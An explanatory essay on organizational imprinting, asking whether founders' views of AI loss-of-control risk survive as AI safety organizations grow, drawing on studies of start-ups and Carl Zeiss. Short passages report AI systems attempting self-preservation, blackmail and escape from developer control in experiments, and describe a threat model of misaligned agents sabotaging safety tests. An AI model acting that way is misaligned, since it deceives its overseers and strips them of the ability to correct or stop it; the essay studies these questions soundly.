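# Founder imprinting in AI safety organizations: what happens to early views of AI risk as groups grow

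## Organizational imprinting and founding threat models

Organizational imprinting is the process by which an organization takes on features of its surroundings during a short formative period and keeps them after those surroundings change. Sociologists have used the idea since the 1960s to explain why many firms, colleges and clubs still resemble the decade they were founded in. It bears on AI safety because several of the field's organizations began with a handful of people who shared a very specific view of how advanced artificial intelligence would cause serious harm.

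Suppose twenty people set up a research group because they fear that someone will build an AI system more capable than its makers, that it will pursue aims nobody meant to give it, and that by the time anyone notices, nobody will be able to switch it off. Over several years, the group hires three hundred machine-learning researchers for their skill with large models, without asking any of them about this fear. If none of the newcomers shares it, the people who do will have gone from the whole staff to one in sixteen. The founders may still run the group, though, and newcomers may pick up the fear from colleagues. Or it may survive only in the mission statement. Early members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, and of the companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic held views of roughly this kind, and the four organizations have since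 grown by very different amounts.

How far apart are founders and recruits likely to be? Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. Of the whole sample, 63% had either never met the term "instrumental convergence" or had heard it and knew no more. The term stands for the claim that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, self-preservation among them, whatever their final goals are, and the fear in the example leans on it heavily. Safety researchers mostly rejected the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (an average of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5), while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Yet the academics also averaged 3.95 on the statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned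 about catastrophic risks. The typical recruit from this pool is no opponent, then. She agrees that somebody ought to worry and has not heard the argument. (Safety researchers made up under a tenth of the sample, mostly from one Cambridge fellowship, and only one person in ten answered Field's email, so the exact size of the gaps deserves little trust.)

### Why founding conditions last

In *Social structure and organizations* (1965, reprinted 2000), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe asked how society affects life inside organizations. He defined an organization as any "set of stable social relations deliberately created" to keep pursuing specific goals, which includes armies and political parties but not families. He argued that founders build with the legal forms, workers and funders available at the time. Organizations founded in the same period therefore resemble one another, and they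 continue to do so long after newer founders have begun to build differently.

Stinchcombe used American college fraternities as one example. National fraternities were founded in waves, one at northern liberal-arts colleges before the Civil War, one in the South just after it, and another early in the twentieth century, largely among students whom the older houses kept out. Generations later, an observer could still guess a good deal about a fraternity's members from when it was founded. In *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (1986), a version of the essay in his selected papers, Stinchcombe used the example of the building trade. City builders still work through specialized crafts, with a subcontractor for each craft, craft unions and a contract with the client. That arrangement developed in European cities before the industrial revolution, and it needed dense settlement,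 courts that enforced contracts and labourers who were free to move between employers.

Stinchcombe gave three reasons why such structures last. The old form may still be the most efficient one for the job. Tradition, vested interests and an ideology built around the form may protect it. Or the organization may face so little competition that it can survive without outperforming the alternatives. The same reasons apply to a founding belief about AI. Members may keep the belief because it is still the best available guide to the danger, because careers and published arguments depend on it, or because donors keep funding the group and no rival can replace it. Persistence alone is therefore not evidence of dogmatism, since a group that had been right from the start would also keep its view.

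*Social Structure & Organizations*, a Talking About Organizations podcast guide to Stinchcombe's chapter, points out that his theory is not deterministic, because founders differ greatly in the backers and workers they can attract. The guide also explains his "liability of newness": new kinds of organization often fail because people inside and outside them have yet to work out how they should run. Studies of imprinting therefore mostly cover survivors. An AI safety group whose founding view put off every donor and recruit would have closed, and would be missing from any study of whether founding views fade.

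### Imprints, accidents and generations

*Imprinting*, a 2013 article by Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik, combined decades of scattered uses of the idea into a three-part definition. An organization passes through a *sensitive period*, a short transition in which it is unusually easy to shape. During that period it comes to reflect prominent features of its environment. Those features then "continue to persist despite significant environmental changes in subsequent periods," a line Marquis quotes from the article in *Theorizing Historical Processes*.

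People tend to forget the last condition, which is that the world has changed and the group has not, or has changed less. If a group's members still read the same authors, take money from the same donors and study the same kind of system as at the start, their unchanged view of the risk needs no special explanation. For AI safety groups, the world has certainly changed. The early groups formed when only a small circle of writers and donors took the danger seriously and nobody had a system that could hold a conversation.

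Applying imprinting to beliefs about AI risk also extends Stinchcombe's argument, which was about organizational forms, such as how a firm hires or contracts. The nearest precedent in Marquis's survey of the literature is his own work with Kunyuan Qiao on Chinese entrepreneurs, whose communist ideological imprint still affects their firms' strategies. Imprinting can therefore apply to convictions, but in that case a whole state taught the conviction to nearly everyone over years. It remains unclear whether a few founders can do the same to strangers they hire.

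Marquis distinguishes imprinting from two other processes that carry the past forward. *Path dependence* can start from something small or accidental, but it depends on later reinforcement, and the influence of the past grows with time. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which people kept because others had already learned it. A *cohort effect* occurs in a generation whose members share experiences over many years and stay alike through collective memory. An imprint, by contrast, depends heavily on initial conditions, lasts because people have internalized it or built it into institutions, and tends to stay stable or decline.

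Imprinting, path dependence and cohort effects would look different from one another in an AI safety group. It is imprinting if the founders feared loss of control and wrote that fear into the charter and the training of new staff, and it is still there after the field has turned to other things. It is path dependence if the first hire happened to know a certain mathematical technique, and the group then won grants with it and trained students in it until switching to other work was no longer practical. It is a cohort effect, and the founders had little to do with it, if researchers who entered the field in the same year think alike at every organization while old and new staff inside each organization disagree. Identifying a cohort effect requires comparing organizations, so the history of a single organization is not enough.

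Marquis notes that an imprint can also start path dependence, and that even the QWERTY layout was probably no accident, since its designers wanted to keep the arms of early typewriters from colliding. Similarly, a founding view of AI risk could shape the first research agenda, which would attract people who find it convincing, and they would then strengthen the view. An imprint alone should hold steady or weaken, so if a view has hardened, something else must have strengthened it.

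Later work suggests that an organization may carry several layers of imprints. Founding is the obvious sensitive period, but a stock-market listing, a merger or a change of main business can open another. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, studied this in a social venture whose entrepreneurs left soon after starting it. Ordinary members maintained the original imprint without the founders' direction. New leaders then reworked it and combined it with their own aims, so the imprint persisted but its function and expression changed.

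Marquis and Tilcsik argued in 2013 that imprints can decay or grow stronger, and that the reason a feature arose may have little to do with its current use. A founding fear of runaway AI, for example, might begin as a reason to do a certain kind of mathematics and survive as a reason to ask for regulation or a way to recruit idealistic engineers. *History matters for organizations* (Marquis and Qiao, 2025) goes further, splitting an organization's past into short "junctures", when structures and cultures form, and longer stretches in which the influence of those junctures grows, holds or weakens. It combines these into six ideal types, including imprinting, "inertial decay" and "dissipation", so a theorist of imprinting no longer has to treat a fading past as an exception. But the theory now fits almost any outcome, whether a group keeps its founders' view or loses it. Predicting which will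 happen requires knowing the mechanisms, such as the early decisions, teaching, role modelling and formal rules that *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting* traces in the archives of the optics maker Carl Zeiss.

### What a threat model is

A *threat model*, a term borrowed from computer security, is a specific account of what system would cause harm, by what steps and under what conditions. A *founding threat model* is the one that a group's founders shared and used to justify starting the group. The claim that "AI could be dangerous" is too general to qualify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers a simple template of hazard, event and consequence. In its example of a sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it makes bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. The paper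 also observes that people who discuss this kind of risk have tended to put less work into concrete scenarios.

*Loss-of-control risk* is the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and that nobody can correct or stop them anymore. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a recent version, in which a company lets AI agents take over more and more of its own AI research. Some of the agents are misaligned, meaning they pursue unintended aims. They help build the next system, which is more capable and also misaligned, and they sabotage the tests that would have revealed the problem. The company sees nothing wrong and uses the new system to help build its successor.

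In cases of misuse, the threat comes from a person. For example, someone who wants to kill many people asks a capable model for help with a pathogen, and the model obeys without malfunctioning. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes identifying which capabilities would be dangerous, measuring whether a model has them, and then using security and deployment limits to keep bad actors away from them. These measures do little if the threat comes from agents inside the organization.

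The two threat models can also conflict. Methods that make a model do what its operator wants defend against misalignment, but *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that they can increase the risk of misuse, and that the size of the increase depends on who has access to the model. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, leaves it most exposed to misuse. A group that switches from one threat model to the other has therefore changed its work, even if it still publicly describes that work as "safety".

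Searching company documents for the phrase "loss of control" is an unreliable way to find the threat model, because some documents describe the threat under other names and others use the phrase without describing the threat. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes many writers on the subject for never defining control or what people would lose. Google DeepMind's paper does not use loss of control as a category. It covers the cases that people cause deliberately under misuse and the unintended ones under misalignment, and it sets aside as "structural" the gradual kind, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

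A founding threat model *persists* if the group still holds it in recognizable form after its surroundings have changed. The details can change. For example, a founder who in 2005 pictured one program rewriting its own code may now picture teams of agents training their successors, but keep most of the steps in the account. The threat model *fades* when fewer members hold it, when it becomes one item on a long list, or when it stops affecting what the group does. It *hardens* when members become more confident of it, agree on it more closely, or respond less to evidence about it. These changes need not happen together. Members may reasonably grow more confident because events have supported their view, and a group becomes more uniform when its doubters resign, even if nobody who stays has changed their mind.

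### Four places to look

Data on what members believe is the most direct evidence and the scarcest. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, asked people at several organizations how likely it was that AI systems not doing what their deployers intended would make the future drastically worse than it could have been (*Existential risk from AI survey results*). Respondents from MIRI gave an average of 0.8 and those from OpenAI about 0.21. But only 44 people answered, five of them from MIRI, and some may have known that Bensinger was a pessimist. His respondents averaged 0.4 for unintended behaviour alone, while a separate survey of 75 people averaged 0.23 for any existential catastrophe from AI, including through misuse. Bensinger suspected that the difference came from the other survey's multiple-choice format, which had fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%. Since two polls of similar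 people can differ this much, small changes over time are weak evidence that views have shifted.

A probability of catastrophe also doesn't specify how the catastrophe would happen. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect*, reported a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put 5% on an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Researchers could agree on that figure while expecting very different causes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew 26.8%, followed by centralization of power at 23.5%. A group that recruits from such a pool takes in several threat models rather than a single rival to its own.

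Official documents are easier to find but also easier to misread as evidence of founders' views. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, names "loss of control" and "misuse" as the two categories of risk in its safety framework, the published rules on which dangers call for which safeguards. This looks close to the founding concern of groups like MIRI. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that NAVER did not break loss of control down any further and justified its categories by citing harms that many people voice concern over. Regulation can have the same effect. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, so a company may now write about it at length even if none of its founders ever worried about it.

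The teams and research that organizations pay for have changed a great deal across the field. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of safety research and the closest to the early fear of a superhuman agent, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Because the total number of papers grew, a few dozen theorists could have kept publishing at the same rate while their share fell sharply.

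Decisions such as whether to train a larger model, delay a release, or turn down an investor show how far an organization will act on a belief when doing so requires a sacrifice. They are also the hardest evidence to get, because outsiders rarely learn which options a company rejected or why. The decisions that are visible may contradict the company's documents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, the leading developers are handing a growing share of their research to AI agents and intend to hand over more, and some of those developers have published warnings about misaligned agents.

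Founders' beliefs, official documents and staff interest can change independently, so a claim such as "the company abandoned its founding view" is usually too broad to be judged true or false. Founders may keep their original beliefs while their lawyers widen the official list of risks. Or the staff may lose interest in the founding view while the charter stays the same because nobody has a reason to amend it.

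### Dilution, incentives and learning

Even a well-documented change in an organization's view of AI risk has several possible causes. The change counts as *dilution* if it results from a shift in the mix of staff, as a *response to incentives* if it results from money or competition, and as *learning* if it results from evidence that would have changed the founders' minds too.

If dilution explains a shift in an organization's views, early members should still hold their old view, and the average should have moved only because others joined. The shift should also be largest in the teams that hired most. If incentives explain it, the timing should match an investment, a product launch or a rival's release. Documents and decisions also tend to change before private beliefs do, if those change at all. Learning should show up in people whose change of view neither hiring nor money can explain,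 such as founders who have left or researchers at organizations with nothing to sell. The best evidence for learning is an old statement by a founder of what would change their mind, followed by what they described actually happening.

The reason for the collapse in agent foundations' share of safety research is still open to dispute. *Whose Safety?* connects the shift in safety research with the move towards large language models. The shift may reflect a dilution of founders' views, since the people who entered the field knew how to train networks, not how to prove theorems about ideal agents, and the companies that pay for much of the research also sell chat models and need them to behave. But it may equally reflect learning, since the systems that arrived were language models, and a founder who had expected something else had good reason to study them. A single advance can bring in new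 staff, money and evidence within the same year, and publication counts cannot separate their effects.

Learning is the hardest of the three to establish, because people disagree about what the evidence shows. In controlled experiments, AI systems have attempted self-preservation, blackmail and copying themselves out of their developers' control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats these as possible early warnings of loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on eight properties that loss of control would require, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. They rated the case "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Deception had the broadest support, while the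 evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The systems studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier and were already a generation old when the review came out.

A founder who feared loss of control from the start can read these results as confirmation, while a sceptical recruit can answer that most of them come from artificial set-ups. Uuk and colleagues add that their findings do not refute the theoretical arguments, because the dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable systems than anyone had tested. This is logically sound, but it also lets someone who holds the founding view set aside almost any reassuring experiment and wait for tests on more capable systems, which outsiders can hardly tell apart from having a closed mind. A clearer sign of a closed mind is uneven treatment, where members of a group accept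 an artificial experiment when a model schemes in it but dismiss an equally artificial one when the model does not.

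## What has been measured in start-ups and at Carl Zeiss

Most of the evidence on how long founders' ideas last comes from companies outside AI. The two most detailed research projects are about a founder's *blueprint*, a model of how the organization should work, which early decisions build into the organization. In the 1990s, a Stanford group asked the founders of more than 150 young Silicon Valley technology firms what they had in mind at the start, then tracked the firms. More recently, Markus Becker of the University of Southern Denmark studied the German optics maker Carl Zeiss, using its archives for 1846 to 1990.

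### Asking founders what they had in mind

The Stanford researchers wanted firms young enough for the founders to remember how the firms began. They chose companies in fields such as computing, telecommunications, semiconductors and medical technology that had at least ten employees and, with a few exceptions, were no more than ten years old. The typical firm was six years old. According to *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), the main question was whether the founder had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" when starting the company. Interviewers then asked the current chief executive the same question about the present day.

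Founders gave different answers about what they expected to keep people at the firm, whom they meant to hire, and how they planned to keep the work on track. With three or four options for each, 36 combinations were possible, but most founders who had a clear pattern used one of five combinations.

| Blueprint | What keeps people | Whom to hire | What keeps work on track | Share of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
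| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the skills for the task | Colleagues and culture | 34% |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | People who fit in | Colleagues and culture | 13% |
| Star | Interesting work | People with long-term promise | Professional standards | 11% |
| Autocracy | Money | People with the skills for the task | Direct oversight by the boss | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the skills for the task | Formal procedures | 6% |

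The shares include founders who nearly matched a blueprint, and about 30% of founders fitted none of the five. Two researchers coded each transcript separately. When an answer was unclear, they used that question's default, and the three defaults together make up the engineering blueprint. Some founders coded as "engineering" may therefore have had no particular blueprint.

The more obvious worry is memory, since a founder looking back over six years may describe the current company as the original plan. Baron and his co-authors reasonably argued that, if this were happening, the current chief executive's answers should match the present firm better than the founder's recollections do. They report this comparison for only one feature, the amount of management and administration. The founder's blueprint was strongly related to that feature of the firm at the time of the interview, while the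 chief executive's was unrelated to it. Some founders also volunteered that their original ideas had been naive.

### What outlasted the founder

In *The Road Taken* (1996), Baron, Burton and Hannan found that the founder's model affected which personnel policies a firm adopted and when, and how soon it appointed its first full-time human resources manager. In *Building the iron cage* (1999), the same team reported that firms whose founders had a bureaucratic blueprint later acquired more managers and administrators than otherwise similar firms, especially compared with firms whose founders had a commitment blueprint.

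The blueprint often did not survive a change of leader. Baron and colleagues found the same blueprint on all three dimensions in 64.3% of firms where a founder was still chief executive, but in 23.6% of firms where someone else had taken over. So most successors held a different view from the founder on how to run the company, while the founder's view still predicted how much administration the company had. If the same holds for AI safety groups, a department that the founders set up because they feared loss of control is weak evidence that the present leaders fear it too.

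Commitment blueprints lasted better than engineering ones. Among 21 firms whose founders favoured commitment or something close to it, 71% still had a commitment blueprint at the time of the interview, and none had become a bureaucracy. About half of the 50 engineering firms had kept their blueprint, and a quarter had become bureaucracies. These groups are small, but a blueprint based on love of the company seems harder to drop quietly than one based on being good at the job.

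*Building the iron cage* also reports that firms with a larger proportion of women in their first year became less bureaucratic than comparable firms. The make-up of the early staff had a lasting effect separate from anyone's ideas, so a researcher who credits a persistent feature to the founder's convictions may be wrong.

### What it cost to change the blueprint

Staff turnover averaged 13% a year in the firms that supplied usable figures. Baron and colleagues predicted the square root of turnover from the number of dimensions, from none to three, on which the chief executive's blueprint differed from the founder's. In their simplest model, the baseline was 2.59, and each changed dimension added 0.66. Predicted turnover is therefore 2.59², or about 7% a year, in a firm that had changed none of the dimensions, and (2.59 + 3 × 0.66)², or about 21%, in one that had changed all three. The article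 reports a gap of 3.92 percentage points because it squares the difference between the two roots. The model requires squaring each root first, which gives a gap of about 14 points. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for the firm's size, age, industry and financing.

Differences of this size soon change who works at a company. If 13% of employees leave each year, 57% of an original group remain after four years, compared with fewer than 30% if 26% leave each year.

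The data recorded how long current employees had been at the firm, but not who had left. For each dimension on which the blueprint had changed, the share of staff with five or more years at the firm was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5 points higher, even after adjusting for recent turnover. Baron and his co-authors tentatively concluded that the "old guard" had become disenchanted and left. They also considered whether newcomers had arrived expecting the old company and left when they found the new one, but the figures did not fit that explanation. In an AI safety group, the old guard would be the people most likely to hold the founding threat model, so a change of course could remove the members who might have argued against it.

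Firms may instead have changed their blueprints because staff were already leaving. The researchers could not rule this out because they could not date the changes. In the interviews, people often complained that a change in culture had been divisive, but the researchers found nobody who described changing the culture in response to high turnover. The arrival of a new chief executive no longer predicted turnover once they accounted for the change in blueprint, which suggests that employees minded a new chief executive mainly when the blueprint changed too.

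Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, dealt with the timing problem by following 154 of the firms until June 2001 and comparing blueprints measured at the start with later failures. Twenty-eight firms failed, meaning they disbanded, disappeared without trace, or sold themselves in a deal that commentators treated as a defeat. Firms that had changed their blueprint failed at about three times the rate of those that had not. Appointing an outsider as chief executive without changing the blueprint made no detectable difference to the failure rate.

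The figure of "about three times" is rough. The model estimated some twenty effects from 28 failures, and its test statistic implies a 95% range from just above one to about nine. Although the blueprint change came before the collapse, some hidden trouble could have caused both. Changing the blueprint had no clear effect on a firm's chance of reaching the stock market. Among the 42 firms that reached it during the study, market value grew about 5% a month more slowly if the firm had changed its blueprint without bringing in an outside chief executive, and about 3% a month more slowly if it had done both.

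The researchers plausibly suggest that the change did less damage under an outsider because staff expect a new boss to change things, whereas a founder who does so is breaking a promise made in person. By that reasoning, founders who stay and change their minds about AI risk should meet more resentment than successors who never held the founding view.

### Four ways in at Carl Zeiss

The Stanford interviews reveal little about how a founder's idea becomes part of a company, which is the subject of *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*. Becker made six trips to archives in Jena, where Carl Zeiss opened his workshop in 1846, and collected or excerpted more than 300 internal documents, including minutes, plans, letters and rule books.

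Zeiss believed strongly that microscopes should be made with extreme precision and that their lenses should be designed by calculation instead of the trial and error other makers relied on. The mathematician he first asked for help died without succeeding. Ernst Abbe, a physicist, joined in 1866 and had a working theory by 1872. Neither Zeiss nor Abbe had a plan for how to organize a company, but their views about how to do the work ended up determining much of its organization. Becker identifies four mechanisms by which this happened.

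The first was early decisions. Between 1872 and 1889 the firm grew from fewer than 40 employees to more than 350, and the partners had to divide up work that a single craftsman had once done from start to finish. They did so to suit their two ideas, with different people calculating, drawing and measuring. These specialties became offices, and later managers kept adding to them, from two calculation offices in 1899 to three in 1919 and five by 1943. Hiring and dismissals followed the same pattern. Zeiss took on August Löber in 1847, and Abbe later praised Löber's sense for exactness and described him as the direct or indirect teacher of all the firm's optical workers. On a round of the shop floor in the mid-1880s, Zeiss inspected one man's microscope stands without a word, had him carry them to the anvil and smashed them one by one with a hammer, after which the man left the firm.

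Teaching was slower and more thorough. For two years, Abbe spent two hours every day questioning a young recruit, Max Fischer, about everything Fischer had done, down to how individual letters had affected their recipients. Abbe abruptly stopped the sessions once he was satisfied that Fischer would handle matters as he would. Fischer worked beside him for thirteen years and, according to a later account, could tell what Abbe would have approved even in new situations.

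Through role modelling, Abbe's successors picked up his way of working without instruction. Abbe calculated lenses, reorganized the workshops and ran the business, and he refused to delegate even trivial matters. The directors who came after him took on similarly broad jobs, and one of them, Rudolph Straubel, called this "Abbe's spirit". Neither precision nor calculation requires a director to do everything, so they had copied his habits as well as his ideas. Management jobs at the firm remained broad for at least a century.

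Formal rules came last, after Abbe had been designing microscopes by calculation for two decades, so they recorded what people at Zeiss already did. In 1891 he transferred ownership to a foundation, and he then wrote statutes of 122 paragraphs with a 58-page commentary on his reasons. At least one member of the management board had to be a scientist. The firm could enter only businesses that kept science and technology closely linked, and it could not diversify elsewhere even as an investment.

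### The division of the firm

American troops reached Jena in April 1945. They left on 1 July, when the town passed to the Soviet zone, and took 77 of Carl Zeiss's most important staff with them to start a new firm in the West. The Jena firm had lost many of its people, and all its patent documents and technical drawings had disappeared. It came under state ownership in 1948.

Managers in both firms re-established calculation offices, development offices and measurement units. Four decades later, the two firms were still patenting in much the same technical fields, with a correlation of 0.93, according to a study by Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander that Becker cites.

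This is much stronger evidence than a company that stays the same in the same market, because the market may be what keeps it from changing. Here one firm competed for customers and the other worked within a planned economy, so their surroundings should have made them diverge. Lost documents could not have kept them alike, and Abbe's statutes had no legal force in the East after 1948. The remaining common factor was that both firms had people who had learned the trade under the old system and felt bound by it. When the authorities first tried to nationalize the Jena firm, in 1947, employees petitioned to keep the foundation as it was. The attempt failed, but the firm was nationalized a year later.

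Some of the likeness may arise because both firms made lenses, and the physics of lenses is the same under any government. Anyone designing a good microscope after 1945 would have wanted people who could calculate, even without Abbe's influence, and Becker has no third optics firm to compare. He also chose Zeiss because historians already knew it as an extreme case of persistence, so his study can explain how an imprint survives but can't be used to estimate how often one does.

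Even at Zeiss, some early features gradually disappeared. Abbe's generation had left research to the heads of the product departments, and Zeiss kept this arrangement between the wars while other companies were building central research laboratories. The Jena firm created central departments in 1946. The western firm set up some central units but otherwise kept the old arrangement until the mid-1960s.

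### How imprints give way

About half of the firms in the Stanford sample had already changed their blueprint when the interviewers arrived, so Zeiss can hardly be typical. Warren Boeker, in *Strategic Change* (1989), found that founding conditions shape a firm's first strategy by creating a consensus inside the firm, and that later conditions affect how far the firm sticks to it. Unlike a building or a legal charter, a consensus can fail because new people join who were never part of it.

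The arrival of a new chief executive is the clearest such condition in the Stanford figures. The evidence for business trouble is less clear. Hannan and colleagues looked for predictors of a change of blueprint and found that only industry, revenue and age were significant. The people they interviewed also disagreed about what had caused the changes.

AcaWiki's *Organizational growth* summarizes research on American semiconductor firms founded between 1978 and 1985. The founding team affected a firm's growth more than later chief executives did, and its influence increased over the years. But because sales compound, an early lead can have a growing effect long after everyone has forgotten what the founding team believed, so this finding gives little reason to expect founding beliefs to strengthen.

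An imprint can also come from a firm's early environment rather than its founder. In a 2006 study of firms in Lithuania, Aldas Kriauciunas and Prashant Kale traced the firms' difficulty in changing how they operated to the socialist economy that had formed them. The equivalent in AI safety would be a group whose outlook came from the donors and online forums of its early years and would have been much the same under different founders.

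Founders also differ in how they respond when circumstances change. Becker describes work by Tiona Zuzul and Mary Tripsas (2020) comparing founders who saw themselves as revolutionaries with those who saw themselves as discoverers. The revolutionaries turned down useful changes that they felt would make the company less novel, while the discoverers prioritized experimentation and change. If one AI safety founder set out to spread a warning and another to investigate a problem, their groups could start with the same threat model and still treat contrary evidence differently.

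An imprint can change even while everyone professes loyalty to it. In the social venture that De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips studied, people who wanted a change made it legitimate by tying it to the original idea. An AI company could do the same by quoting its founding charter in support of a decision that its writers would have opposed. Continued use of the founders' language is therefore weak evidence that the company still holds their views. A better check is whether what the founders wrote in the first year would have ruled out what the company is doing now.

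### Blueprints that founders bring with them

Many blueprints predate the company because founders carry a former employer's culture into the new firm, a process called *cultural spawning*. One founder whom Baron and colleagues classed as bureaucratic had worked for two large, well-established technology firms and said both had influenced her design. Her first task as chief executive was to write an employee handbook, and she introduced written performance reviews in the first year, although the company still had fewer than 50 people.

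Founders can also bring a culture from a profession. The star blueprint resembles academic science in its emphasis on exceptional people and their independence. Among the Stanford firms, 42.3% of those in medical technology and research began with this blueprint, compared with 1.6% of those in other industries. Many founders of the medical technology and research firms came from universities, but some of the gap probably reflects the work itself, since a company doing basic research needs scientists whatever its founder's background.

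Because of cultural spawning, similar views of AI risk at a company and its offshoot do not confirm each other. When researchers leave one AI company to start another, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they may bring their view of the danger with them. Differences between the two companies are more informative but still ambiguous, because people who leave in a dispute may build the new organization in reaction to whatever they disliked about the old one.

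### From blueprints to beliefs about risk

A blueprint is a plan for running a company, whereas a threat model is a set of claims about the world. The claim that a sufficiently capable AI system will resist correction is true or false regardless of how many people in the organization believe it. A blueprint may prove expensive or unpopular, but it isn't true or false in that way, so a company that drops the star blueprint has only changed its policy.

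Zeiss also had regular evidence that precision and calculation were worth the trouble, because customers could look through its microscopes and compare them with a rival's. Its founding ideas may have lasted for a century largely because they worked. A threat model that ends in human extinction gets no such test, and partial evidence from experiments leaves much open to interpretation. Loyalty and habit could therefore preserve a mistaken threat model for longer than they could have preserved a bad method of grinding lenses, and a correct one could go out of fashion before anything happened to confirm it.

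Becker's mechanisms also pass on behavior more easily than belief. Siegfried Czapski, who succeeded Abbe, told the workers in 1903 that they had to follow what Abbe had written down whether they liked it or not. That can work for lenses, because a worker who measures accurately only because he has to is as useful as one who believes in measuring. A safety researcher who runs the required tests without believing in the danger behind them will also do well enough while the tests fit the systems. But when a new kind of system arrives that no rule covers, somebody has to work out what could go wrong. Fischer could do the equivalent for Abbe after two years of daily questioning, but no laboratory that hires hundreds of people can give each of them that.

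The Stanford finding on turnover should apply best to groups whose members joined because of the threat model. The threat model is part of what they signed up for, as attachment to the company was in a commitment firm, so early staff would probably leave if a leader abandoned it. But a group can change its view of the danger without changing how it hires, pays and supervises people. The Stanford team recorded ideas about employment and business strategy, not beliefs about danger, so its data cannot show whether people would leave over such a change.

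Survivorship bias affects most research on imprinting, including the Stanford project. *The Road Taken* criticized earlier studies for it, and the project was an attempt to do better, but its sample still included only firms that had reached ten employees and were operating when the researchers drew it. If changing the blueprint triples the risk of failure, many firms that changed early would already have failed, and the remaining firms would make founders' ideas look more durable than they are. The sample also leaves out firms that failed because they refused to change, so it may make refusing to change look safer than it is.

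The Stanford method may apply to AI safety groups better than the Stanford results do. An interviewer could ask each founder of a group to describe their original threat model, and then ask the current leaders to describe theirs. Coders who did not know which answers came from founders could compare the two sets. Relying on founders' memories would be less of a problem than it was in Silicon Valley, because many people who worried early about AI wrote down their reasons at the time.

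## How hiring, socialization and departures change a group's beliefs

Interviews with founders and chief executives leave out most of the staff. In a growing group, the average member's beliefs depend on whom the group hires, how many newcomers adopt the founding view, and who leaves. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how large each effect can be.

### A model of a growing group

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real organization. Let *m* be the share of staff who hold the founding threat model. Over a year, a fraction *s* of the people who don't hold it adopt it. Then *g* new people arrive for each current employee, and a share *h* of those arrivals already hold it. Next year's share is:

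(*m* + *s*(1 − *m*) + *gh*) / (1 + *g*)

The numerator adds up the employees who already hold the founders' views, those who convert to them, and the recruits who arrive sharing them. The denominator is the size of the staff after hiring. Both are expressed per current employee.

Suppose a group has 20 members, 18 of whom hold the founding view. It doubles every year (*g* = 1), and 40% of recruits agree with the founders. That percentage is probably too high for a group that recruits from machine learning at large, since most of the people Field surveyed knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. If nobody changes their mind, the share who hold the founding view falls from 90% to 65% after one year, 52.5% after two and 46.25% after three. The group then has 160 members, and the 74 who hold the view are a minority, although there are about four times as many of them as at the start.

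Persuasion slows the fall. If 30% of non-holders adopt the view each year, the share after three years is 55.4%.

| Growth per year | Non-holders who adopt the view each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 65% | 52.5% | 46.25% | 40% |
| 100% | 30% | 66.5% | 58.3% | 55.4% | 54% |
| 20% | 0% | 81.7% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 40% |
| 20% | 30% | 84.2% | 80.8% | 78.8% | 76% |

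The long-run share is (*s* + *gh*) / (*s* + *g*), an average of 100% and *h*, weighted by how fast the group persuades and how fast it grows, respectively. It does not depend on the starting share, so a group that began with 90% holders and one that began with 10% reach the same share if they hire and teach alike. The model therefore contains no imprint in Marquis and Tilcsik's sense. Founding conditions have a lasting effect only if they change *s* or *h*, for example because the founders still interview every applicant or because new staff still work through the founders' reading list.

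Without persuasion, the speed of growth makes no difference either. An eightfold expansion lowers the share who hold the founding view from 90% to 46.25%, whether it takes three years or, at 20% growth a year, a little over eleven. Fast growth weakens a founding view more than slow growth does only because it leaves less time to persuade newcomers.

Ordinary turnover has the same kind of effect as extra growth. Suppose the group growing at 20% also loses 13% of its staff each year, the average in the Stanford firms, and replaces them from the same pool. Its long-run share drops from 76% to about 66%, even if those who leave have the same beliefs as those who stay.

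### Who leaves

People who leave often hold different beliefs from those who stay, so departures can change the share of staff who hold the founding view even if no one changes their mind. In the group that doubled in size each year for three years without persuading anyone, 74 of 160 staff hold that view. If 20 of them resign, the share falls to 54 of 140, or 38.6%. If 20 of the other staff resign instead, it rises to 52.9%, 14 percentage points higher than in the first case.

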